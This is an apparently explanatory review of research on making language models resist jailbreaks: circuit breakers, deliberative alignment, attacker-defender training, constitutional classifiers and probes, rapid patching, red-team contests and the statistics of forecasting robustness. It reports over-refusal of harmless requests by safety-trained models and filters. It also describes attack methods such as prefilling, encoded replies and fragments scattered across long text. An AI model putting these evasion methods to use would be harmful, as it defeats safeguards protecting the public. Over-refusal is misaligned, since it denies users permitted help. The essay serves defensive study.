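In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt harmful answers instead of teaching the model to refuse more requests. People can ask for dangerous instructions in endless ways, but a model has to represent the dangerous content internally to write it. If training makes that representation unusable, the wording of the request should matter much less.

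The method needs two collections of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and refusals. A frozen copy of the original model provides a reference. For a harmful answer, training compares the model's internal state $r_{\text{new}}$ with the copy's state $r_{\text{old}}$ and penalises any similarity in direction:

$$L_{\text{harm}} = \max\left(0,\ \cos(r_{\text{old}}, r_{\text{new}})\right)$$

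The cosine is 1 when the two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, where the penalty disappears. For ordinary text, the penalty is the distance between the states, so the model has to stay as it was:

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \lVert r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

Training starts with all the weight on the first penalty and gradually shifts half of it to the second. When the finished model begins a harmful answer, its internal state changes so that it can't usefully continue, and the reply becomes incoherent or turns into a refusal.

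Zou and colleagues compared this with ordinary safety training and with a Mistral model that other researchers had trained specifically against GCG. These are some of the success rates:

| Attack | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, trained against GCG | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, ordinary | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
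| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Rewriting by another model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Average, including five other attacks | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The model trained against GCG resisted GCG well but still failed on 59.9% of requests that another language model had rewritten. It also lost about a fifth of its score on a test of conversation quality, while circuit breakers left Mistral's score almost unchanged. Circuit breakers protected against a wider range of attacks than training against GCG did, even though their training text wasn't built around any particular attack.

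This is better evidence for a shared weakness than the experiment by Qi and colleagues, because it includes translation and rewriting attacks, which don't need to force the opening of a reply. But the attacks weren't completely new to the designers, because Zou and colleagues chose some of their training settings by testing on attacks from the same benchmark. The benefit also varied by attack. On Llama-3, the success rate fell by 96% for prefilling but only 60% for rewriting.

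The original tests made the defence look more robust than it was, as happened with many image defences. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% attack success rate by directly altering the numbers that represent the input inside the model. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% and 15.7% for attacks of this kind. An ordinary user can't make such changes, and Schwinn says the result may not carry over to written prompts. But Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) report in *Rapid Response* that people had publicly broken the method within hours of its release.

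### Reasoning about the rules before answering

A model that decides in its first few words whether to refuse has little chance to work out what a disguised request means. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company gave its reasoning models that chance.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It shows this model a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's written policy, and has it reason about the policy before answering. A second model, which is also given the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. It then deletes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, the grader rewards the model for reasoning that leads to replies that follow the policy.

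In OpenAI's example, the o1 model decodes a disguised request, recognises an attempt to trick it and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted a standard set of jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. It also reports that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. But reasoning doesn't always lead to the right decision. The past-tense trick had already worked against o1-preview, an earlier model in the same series.

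Training a weaker model to copy a stronger model's reasoning doesn't fully replace the weaker model's old habits. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with seven teacher models and six students of up to 14 billion parameters, drawing eight replies to each harmful request. For many of the requests that a student had failed in a single try, more than half of the replies were safe. A developer who can choose among replies could therefore often pick a safe one, but an attacker who can keep trying might still get an unsafe one.

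When the student wrote unsafe replies, its internal state also stayed closer to that of the model it had been before the training. When Pathmanathan and Huang kept whichever of the eight replies was least like the old model, the attack success rate fell by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while scores on tests of maths and general knowledge fell by 8% and 11%. A similar reduction was still possible after a further round of training with rewards. So at least in these small models, the training seems to add new reasoning without removing the old behaviour, which still appears some of the time.

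Safety training can make reasoning models refuse far too many harmless requests while still leaving them vulnerable to harmful ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Both refused every harmful request that the text stated directly, but when they had to piece the harmful goal together from fragments, 18% and 45% of their replies, respectively, were still unsafe. Their refusal rates for harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%. Those requests come from a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

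### Training an attacker and a defender together

Adversarial training worked on images because it searched for new worst-case changes at every step. Language models lacked a good enough search, so OpenAI trained a model to attack other models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (July 2026) describe what they call the largest safety training run ever documented. The run used about as much computing power as the reward-based training of one of OpenAI's main models.

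Each round of training begins with a task for a defender model, such as searching the web or answering a user. An attacker model receives a goal and control over one limited part of the defender's input. It can test attacks on the defender and revise them based on the responses before submitting a final version. Automatic checks discard attacks that break the rules. The attacker earns a reward if the defender fails. The defender earns one only if it both resists the attack and completes its original task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything. Both models then update on the results and start the next round slightly better.

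When trained against only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many at once forced it to look for the particular weaknesses of each. With the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its attacks based on each response also succeeded more often than one that sent independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

Most of this work concerns prompt injections, but some rounds used jailbreaks. In those rounds, a grader scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. OpenAI rejects any attack that already contains the harmful content and only asks the model to transform it. This rule handles the problem Rando and colleagues raised about users who paste in dangerous text.

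OpenAI used the attacker to train GPT-5.6 and then tested the model on attacks it had kept out of the training:

- On held-out attacks, tasks and an entire held-out type of work, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every test and 89% in the best one.
- It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.
- When GPT-Red attacked it afresh in scenarios from a 2025 competition, less than 4% of attempts succeeded.
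- It resisted all the attacks that people had written for that competition.

The held-out attacks were a hard test because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. But much of the evidence comes from GPT-Red, which also supplied the attacks used in training, and Wallace and colleagues say people may still find kinds of attack that it misses. The human attacks were a fixed list written for older models, so they don't measure how well GPT-5.6 would resist people who adapt to it.

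The results are promising for jailbreaks but don't measure progress on them well. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that unfold over several turns. The method does show that a developer can now run something like the adversarial training that worked for images, and that the benefit partly carries over to unfamiliar attacks. The spread from just over 50% to 89% suggests that unfamiliar attacks share some, but not all, of their causes with the attacks used in training.

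### Filters trained from a written policy

Anthropic put its main effort into filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters based on a "constitution", a written list of what they should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training then writes thousands of requests and answers that fit each category. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these, disguises them with known jailbreaks, both singly and combined, and has a model invent further attacks. It trains two filters on the results and a large stock of harmless text. One filter checks the user's message. The other estimates after every token how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and cuts the reply off if the estimate gets too high. If the threat changes,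 Anthropic can rewrite the list and generate new training data.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours, and very likely more than 3,000. No single submission got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with the full detail.

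That prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic therefore built a second version focused on chemical weapons, which blocked more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without filters. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. The 3,000 hours of testing covered only the prototype, and the second version, though practical to use, had passed only automated tests.

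### The second generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter fragments of a harmful request across a long harmless text, or get the model to answer in a code that looks innocent to a filter that reads only the answer. The obvious remedy was a filter that reads the request and the reply together, but it used 50% more compute than the old pair of filters, so Anthropic looked for ways to reduce that.

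The largest reduction in computation came from a probe, a simple calculation on the internal states that the model already produces as it writes. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the traffic, to a separate filter. The decision then combines the two scores.

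In the red-team tests, an attack counts as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on six or more of eight questions.

| System | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for request and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
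| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

About 1,700 hours of red teaming the final system turned up one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on all eight questions. But they also define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions in a domain, and the attack found in red teaming meets that definition.

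The counts are also too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system were as vulnerable as the 2025 design, we would expect 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as vulnerable as the system in the third row, that chance would be 48%. The reduction in computing power is much clearer. Anthropic used about a thirtieth as much to get protection that was probably at least as good.

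Paid volunteers may not be the strongest attackers, either. No one in the bounty programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the system in the third row, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

On about 7,000 recorded attempts by red-teamers whose work wasn't in the training data, the best probe let through about 1.4%, almost matching a separate filter that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller language models. The protected model's internal states must therefore contain a good signal of harm even under many jailbreaks, which agrees with the findings of *Any-Depth Alignment*. The model seems to lack a link between recognising harm and refusing, and a probe can supply that link from outside. However, the recorded attackers weren't trying to fool the probe.

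### How much does a second layer add?

Suppose that two filters each miss 1% of attacks and that an attack has to get past both. If their misses are independent, only 0.01% of attacks get through, or one in 10,000. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and 1% get through. In between, the result depends on the correlation $\rho$ between their misses:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

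| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get past both filters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1% |

Two filters trained on the same examples will probably share some blind spots, so multiplying their miss rates makes the system look safer than it is. If each filter misses 1% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of just 0.1, about eleven times as many attacks get past both filters as would if the misses were independent.

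Attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. If 2% of the attacks in a test use a disguise that each filter misses half the time, and both filters catch everything else, each filter misses 1% of attacks overall. If their misses on the disguised attacks are independent, 0.5% of all attacks get past both. But an attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time and succeed on one try in four.

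Developers should therefore combine defenses that fail in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a separate filter were less correlated than those of two separate filters. Combining the probe with one filter also stopped more attacks than combining two filters, and it took less compute. This is probably because the probe uses the model's internal states, while the filters use only the text.

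Adding filters can also add false alarms. If either of two filters can block a message, and each wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, together they can wrongly block up to 0.2%. Anthropic's system limits this by having the probe pass suspicious exchanges to the second filter instead of blocking them itself. But the second filter never checks anything the probe misses. If each stage independently missed 1% of attacks, almost 2% would get through. The probe therefore has to be very sensitive, and it passes on about 110 exchanges for each one the system refuses.

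### Patching after the fact

A developer can watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly instead of trying to stop every attack in advance. Peng and colleagues tested how much a developer could learn from one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, they had a language model describe the strategy and write as many as 1,000 imitations using other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned a filter on a mix of these imitations and harmless messages, and set its threshold so it would refuse about as often as before.

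On new requests that used the same versions of the jailbreaks, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240. The researchers also prepared variants that the filter hadn't seen. For example, one variant replaced a jailbreak's cipher with a different code, and another put the request inside a paragraph of prose instead of a programming task. On these variants, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15.

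The patch therefore blocked close variants of each attack as well as the original wording. The imitations were essential. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with all the imitations. They also tried matching patterns of characters, which worked well on the original versions but much less well on the variants.

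But every variant belonged to a family the filter had already been exposed to. The experiment doesn't show whether a patch against ciphers would help against role play or a trick nobody has invented yet. It leaves open whether developers are repairing a few common weaknesses or patching an endless list of families one at a time.

Patching also depends on someone noticing the attack. It works best when an attacker needs many successful exchanges to do serious harm, because the developer can step in partway. It is much less useful if a single answer is enough, or if a skilled attacker keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it only for the most dangerous requests. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who know how the patching works might design attacks to exploit it.

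### Strong and weak systems in 2026

Defences in one company's system don't protect another's. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every plain harmful request about weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and cyberattacks. Yet a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks each worked on 99.6% of requests. One used false claims of authority and took 45 minutes, and the other used prefilling and took 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

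This result is stronger evidence of neglect than of any limit on robustness. A developer would have found the problem by testing the new model against jailbreaks already published for the old one, and Peng and colleagues had shown in 2024 that one example can be enough to patch a jailbreak. Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer can't patch copies of an open-weight model after releasing them. But they ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have blocked this jailbreak with filters.

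Two months later, FAR.AI's leaderboard found the same contrast among company-hosted models. Two flagship models resisted every composite attack, and two failed at little cost to the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class that another company already defends against, and that security is therefore "a choice, not a limit of technology." That conclusion is fair for the two weak models but doesn't follow for the strong ones, because the test left out the adaptive attacks most likely to reveal a limit.

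In February 2026, AISI reported that automated search could find universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's comparison is from July, so it doesn't cover newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### What the protection costs and leaves out

The best filters now interfere very little with ordinary use. In a million ordinary requests, the 2025 filters would add 3,800 refusals (0.38%), while the newer system would refuse 500 in total (0.05%). Some of those 500 refusals will be correct, because the figure counts every refusal in real traffic. If the newer system needs only 3.5% of the computing that the 2025 filters needed, it adds less than 1% to the computing required to run the model.

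The overall refusal rate doesn't show who gets refused, though. If 1% of requests concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refuses 5% of requests in those fields. A vaccine researcher would notice that, but almost nobody else would. In fact, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

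The protection also covers a narrow range of harms. Anthropic's red-team results cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show whether the same model will help with fraud, harassment or stalking. Sharma and colleagues would answer that a developer can simply write a new policy and train new filters. FAR.AI's results partly support this, since the two strongest models resisted its cyberattack tests as well as its weapons tests.

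Extending filters to every kind of harm would still be difficult. Few ordinary users ask how to purify a restricted chemical, so a filter can block such requests without affecting many of them. A convincing message from a bank or a program that scans a network for weaknesses has far more legitimate uses, and the text often doesn't reveal who will use it. False alarms would also add up. If a company ran 20 filters for different harms and each wrongly refused a different 0.05% of requests, together they would wrongly refuse 1%, before counting the harms that are harder to tell apart from legitimate work.

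Sharma and colleagues also change the standard of success by concentrating on universal jailbreaks and accepting that red-teamers got some harmful information out of the prototype. That makes sense for weapons, because building one takes many accurate answers. But someone who wants a threatening letter or a fraudulent email needs only one reply, so a system that occasionally leaks an answer could block nearly every weapons project and still give this person what they want.

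## Can the record of red teaming forecast how defences will improve?

The record of red teaming is strong evidence that experts will break the next system they test, but much weaker evidence of how long they will need. Few organisations have tested systems repeatedly, and those that have usually changed the models, the requests or the attackers between tests.

### Ten minutes, then seven hours

In the best-known result, AISI's experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak one system and seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. The expert used a public jailbreak in the first test but had to invent one in the second, which worked about as well. AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer.

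The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. But AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that the same company made both. This matters because Davies reported gaps nearly as large that had nothing to do with the passage of time:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
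|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| One system, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent systems from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

Open-weight models were also 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the published summary of Davies's talk. Someone who tested the better-defended company's system first and the other company's six months later would have reported a tenfold *fall* in robustness.

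Each of these times also comes from a single search, and searches depend on luck. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of searching, a 40-fold difference between two search times gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 1,600 for the true ratio of average times. This model is crude, especially since the first expert only had to apply a known attack, but no reasonable model could give a precise ratio from one search per system.

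Forecasting would be easier if robustness rose with general capability, which researchers measure much more often. AISI compared the two using attacks from a contest it ran in 2025 with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted the attacks ($R^2 = 0.097$). If the comparison covered all 22 models in the contest, the sample is too small to tell whether there is no link or a moderate one.

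There is no newer pair of times to compare, and AISI's posts up to late October 2026 include no second trends report. The closest update is OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which the security vendor Penligent summarises. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing up to the launch, some of them within hours. Its testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning access or inside knowledge that ordinary users lack. One model in that family, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted all of FAR.AI's composites in the same month, so how robust it looked depended on who attacked it and with what access.

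### Contests with thousands of attackers

Gray Swan's public contests provide far more attempts. Participants win prizes for getting anonymous models to break their rules. The company has run 19 contests since September 2024. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results from the latest, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and covered 24 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At those rates, an attacker needs an average of about 330 attempts to break GPT-6.1 Terra and nine to break Nemotron.

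The totals from different contests are easy to mix up:

| Contest | Models | Participants | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent challenge, March–April 2025 | 22 | not stated | 1.8 million | 62,000 (3.4%) |
| Indirect prompt injection, published March 2026 | 13 | 464 | over 272,000 | at least one on every model |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 24 | not stated | not stated | 0.3% to 11.4%, depending on the model |
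| Totals on the tracker with no contest named | 26 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 (2.8%) |

The last row appears directly below the November result on the tracker, but it covers 26 models instead of 24, so it isn't a reliable total for that contest. It also counts messages, while the tracker's 8.5 million figure for all 19 contests counts whole conversations.

The first row comes from Gray Swan (2025). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the research paper on that contest, describes the attacks as prompt injections, so the contest is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. The second row comes from Gray Swan's summary of another contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that contest in full.

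The contests used different models and tasks, so the difference between 3.4% and 2.8% is not evidence of progress. The success rate per attempt also depends on what participants do after they succeed. If a participant finds a good attack and reuses it on ten more tasks, the rate rises even though the model hasn't changed.

Successes are also very unevenly spread. Of the 4,508 participants in the last row, 1,179 broke a model at least once, and those who did averaged 133 successes each. Attempts by one person resemble each other, so millions of attempts contain much less information than the number suggests. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by

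$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the average number of attempts per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts by the same person. Here $m$ is about 1,260. If $\rho$ were 0.1, the 5.7 million attempts would be worth about 45,000 independent ones.

The people taking part have changed too. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that participants in the first contest broke some Chinese open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but someone usually broke them within about a day. Fredrikson thinks models have become substantially more robust since then, and that fewer people are able and willing to attack them because attacking an AI agent takes more technical skill to set up. Fewer attackers would mean fewer successes even if the defences had stayed the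 same, but the success rate per attempt could rise if mainly the weaker attackers leave.

The fixed tests on the Gray Swan tracker are better suited to measuring change, because the company runs the same private set of jailbreaks on each new model. On requests about chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. But the attacks in a fixed test get older, so success rates can keep falling even if new attacks work as well as ever.

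### Hours, dollars and computing

The simplest forecast extrapolates the past increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. If that time grew 40-fold every six months, seven hours would become 280 hours after six months and about 11,000 hours after a year, or more than five years of full-time work for one expert. Roughly a year after the systems in the original comparison, AISI's testers broke GPT-5.6 within hours. This isn't a clean test of the forecast, because they attacked a different domain and had special access, but nothing published in 2026 suggests that experts now need years.

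Dollars per break is a useful measure because it can combine labour, computing and model fees in one number. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in its weakest domain at $24. FAR.AI's other estimates for the same model were $58 and at least $102, depending on the method, so a change of method could easily look like a trend. Model fees also change. If a company halves its prices, an attack that needs the same number of tries costs about half as much.

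In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead measure an attacker's effort in computing operations, which don't depend on prices or on the speed of a particular chip. They borrow the idea of a "work factor" from computer security, where it means the effort needed to break a system. For each number of tries, they plot the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average number of operations it has used. They then read off the number of operations needed to succeed on half of the requests.

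One study tested ten open-weight models with three attacks and up to ten tries per request, and found that whether extra safety training made a model harder to break could depend on the attack. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the training increased the computation needed for one attack, in which another model rewrites the request, from 31 to 45 trillion operations. But it also raised the success rate of another attack, GCG, within ten steps from 36% to 67%. A forecaster would have predicted progress from the rewriting attack alone and decline from GCG alone. Within a single model, the computation needed also varied by up to about five times between types of harm.

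The amount of computing an attack uses can also be a misleading measure of its difficulty. Breaking half of the requests with GCG took 20 times as many operations on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as on one with half a billion. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the search takes correspondingly more operations. Most of the increase therefore comes from the size of the model, not from a longer search. Even the largest search that broke half of the requests in the paper's main results used only about 520 trillion operations, which a data-centre chip can perform in seconds. The count also leaves out an expert's seven hours of thought, which are worth far more than those seconds of computing.

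Jones and colleagues' method forecasts the rare failures of a single model, so it can't predict how robust the next model will be. A developer could still apply it to each new release and compare the forecasts to see whether rare failures were becoming rarer, long before anyone had observed such a failure.

### Do jailbreaks run out as software bugs do?

For decades, software engineers have faced the similar question of whether a program runs out of security holes as people find and fix them. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla looked for signs of this in a public database of vulnerabilities. He couldn't rule out that people had found holes in a given program at a constant rate for years. If they had, each fix removed only a negligible share of the remaining holes.

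*Milk or Wine* (2006) offers more encouraging evidence. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritise security. They separated security holes that were in the code at the start from those introduced by later changes. Reports of the original holes became rarer, but slowly, and half of these holes survived for at least 2.6 years after the study period began.

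A rate like that wouldn't help AI developers much. If people found jailbreaks at the same steady pace, they would discover only about an eighth of the original supply in six months, and a company may have replaced the model by then. Whether the next model also has fewer jailbreaks left to find depends on how much it has in common with the old one. The jailbreak that worked unchanged on both DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is like an old vulnerability in reused code. But retraining can introduce new vulnerabilities, as new code does, for instance when a model learns a language that its safety training didn't cover.

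The effort needed to find each new vulnerability may rise steeply even when many remain. In *Fuzzing* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to software until something crashes. Using data from almost 300 open-source programs, they found that twice as many machines could find the same bugs in half the time. But the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of new bugs to be found in the same time, so each additional bug might require twice as many machines.

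As in best-of-N attacks, the easy targets fall first, and a random search then spends most of its effort finding the same bugs again.

If jailbreaks behave like this, a 40-fold rise in search time doesn't require a fundamental change in the model. Each closed route would double the search time, so the developer might have closed only the five or six easiest routes (five doublings make 32 and six make 64). Another five or six repairs would produce the next 40-fold rise. But an attacker needs only one of the remaining routes, while a developer who tries to find them all by random search needs exponentially more time as the search goes on.

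The comparison with fuzzing fits automated attacks that vary known tricks, but it fits people less well. A person can think of putting requests into the past tense without trying a billion variations, and everyone who hears of the idea can use it immediately.

### How likely is the next jailbreak to be new?

There is a way to estimate how much remains undiscovered without knowing how many kinds of jailbreak exist. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on wartime work by Alan Turing, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have missed. If a sample contains $n$ finds, and $f_1$ kinds turned up exactly once, then

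$$P(\text{next find is a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a red team records 200 successful jailbreaks, sorts them by mechanism and finds that 12 mechanisms occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next success uses an unseen mechanism is 12/200, or 6%.

This works because 12 of the 200 recorded jailbreaks use a mechanism that none of the other 199 share. A jailbreak picked at random from the list therefore has a 6% chance of having a mechanism not found in the rest, and the next one discovered should have about the same chance of using a mechanism not yet on the list.

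The estimate is rough because there are so few finds. If eight other mechanisms occurred exactly twice, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be from 1% to 11%. But the team could track the estimate over time. If the team had 400 successes a few months later, with only eight mechanisms seen once, the estimate would fall to 2%, and the mechanisms *that this team tends to find* would be running low.

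That qualification matters because the formula assumes that every find is an independent draw from one unchanging source. Attackers copy each other, which fills the list with repeats and makes new mechanisms look rarer than they are. When a developer blocks the most common mechanisms, the old counts no longer describe the source. A different team may also search in different places.

Like any count of new tricks, the estimate also depends on how broadly the team defines a mechanism. Nine of the 12 mechanisms seen only once could be unusual encodings. If the team treats all encodings as one mechanism, which it has already seen many times, only three mechanisms seen once remain and the estimate drops to 1.5%. The estimate measures only how often new mechanisms turn up, not how dangerous they will be.

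### What a clean test proves

Sometimes a red team finds nothing. Setting the chance of no breaks in $n$ independent trials, $(1-p)^n$, equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest success rate per trial that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the "rule of three", a thousand trials with no break put the break rate below about 0.3%. If the trials came from a space of 100 million possible variants, up to 300,000 could still work. FAR.AI's 1,000 random composites were a sample of this kind, drawn from an even larger space.

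How much this should worry a developer depends on how the working variants are distributed. If they are scattered, an attacker who tries variants at random needs more than 300 tries on average to find one, but if most of them share one mechanism, an attacker who understands it can produce thousands at will. The bound also covers only the space that the testers sampled, not tricks missing from their collection.

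Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that clean results are informative about common failures and nearly worthless for rare ones. This is the chance that a model passes without a single harmful answer although it has the failure rate shown:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
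| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | practically 0% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 90.5% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model has no failures on them, that is good evidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, but almost no evidence about whether it fails once in 10,000 requests. For the most dangerous requests, even that rate could matter.

Measuring improvement takes more data than this. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 independent prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. By the same formula, they need about 37,000 for each model to detect a cut from 0.1% to 0.05%. Further improvement therefore becomes harder to measure as the best models get better.

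Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence with fewer trials, but testers have to count the trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. For a second, independent trial, another expert has to start again.

How strongly a failed campaign suggests that a system is safe also depends on how often the same team breaks other systems. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. If the team would instead break 85% of acceptable systems, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. To measure how often a team breaks unsafe systems, a laboratory would have to test the team on a model the laboratory knows to be vulnerable and report how often the team succeeds. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models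 but almost never publish the result.

This explains why AISI reports how many hours its experts take to break a system. They have broken every system they have tested, so only the effort required distinguishes a good system from a bad one.

### How the forecasts have done so far

The properly scored forecasts, including those by Feng and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, did fairly well, but they all concern a fixed model under a fixed kind of attack. Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast of hours or dollars per break for future systems and later checked it.

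Two looser predictions have had time to be tested. The first, implied by AISI's perfect record, is that it would also jailbreak the next leading system. The institute had evaluated more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, though it doesn't say how many it tried to jailbreak. If it tried 30, the rule of three puts the share of similar systems that would have survived below about 10%. The prediction held for GPT-5.6.

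The second prediction came from Davies in December 2025, who expected attacks to become more complex wherever determined attackers face determined defenders. Evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. In February, AISI introduced an automated attack against the best-defended systems. In June, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises had almost stopped working on the two Claude models, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies accounted for most of the remaining successes. But the prediction included no numbers, so it would have been hard to prove wrong.

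Attackers' progress is the biggest obstacle to a better forecast. The time a team needs depends on both sides:

$$\text{hours to a break} = \frac{\text{difficulty of the system}}{\text{attackers' speed}}$$

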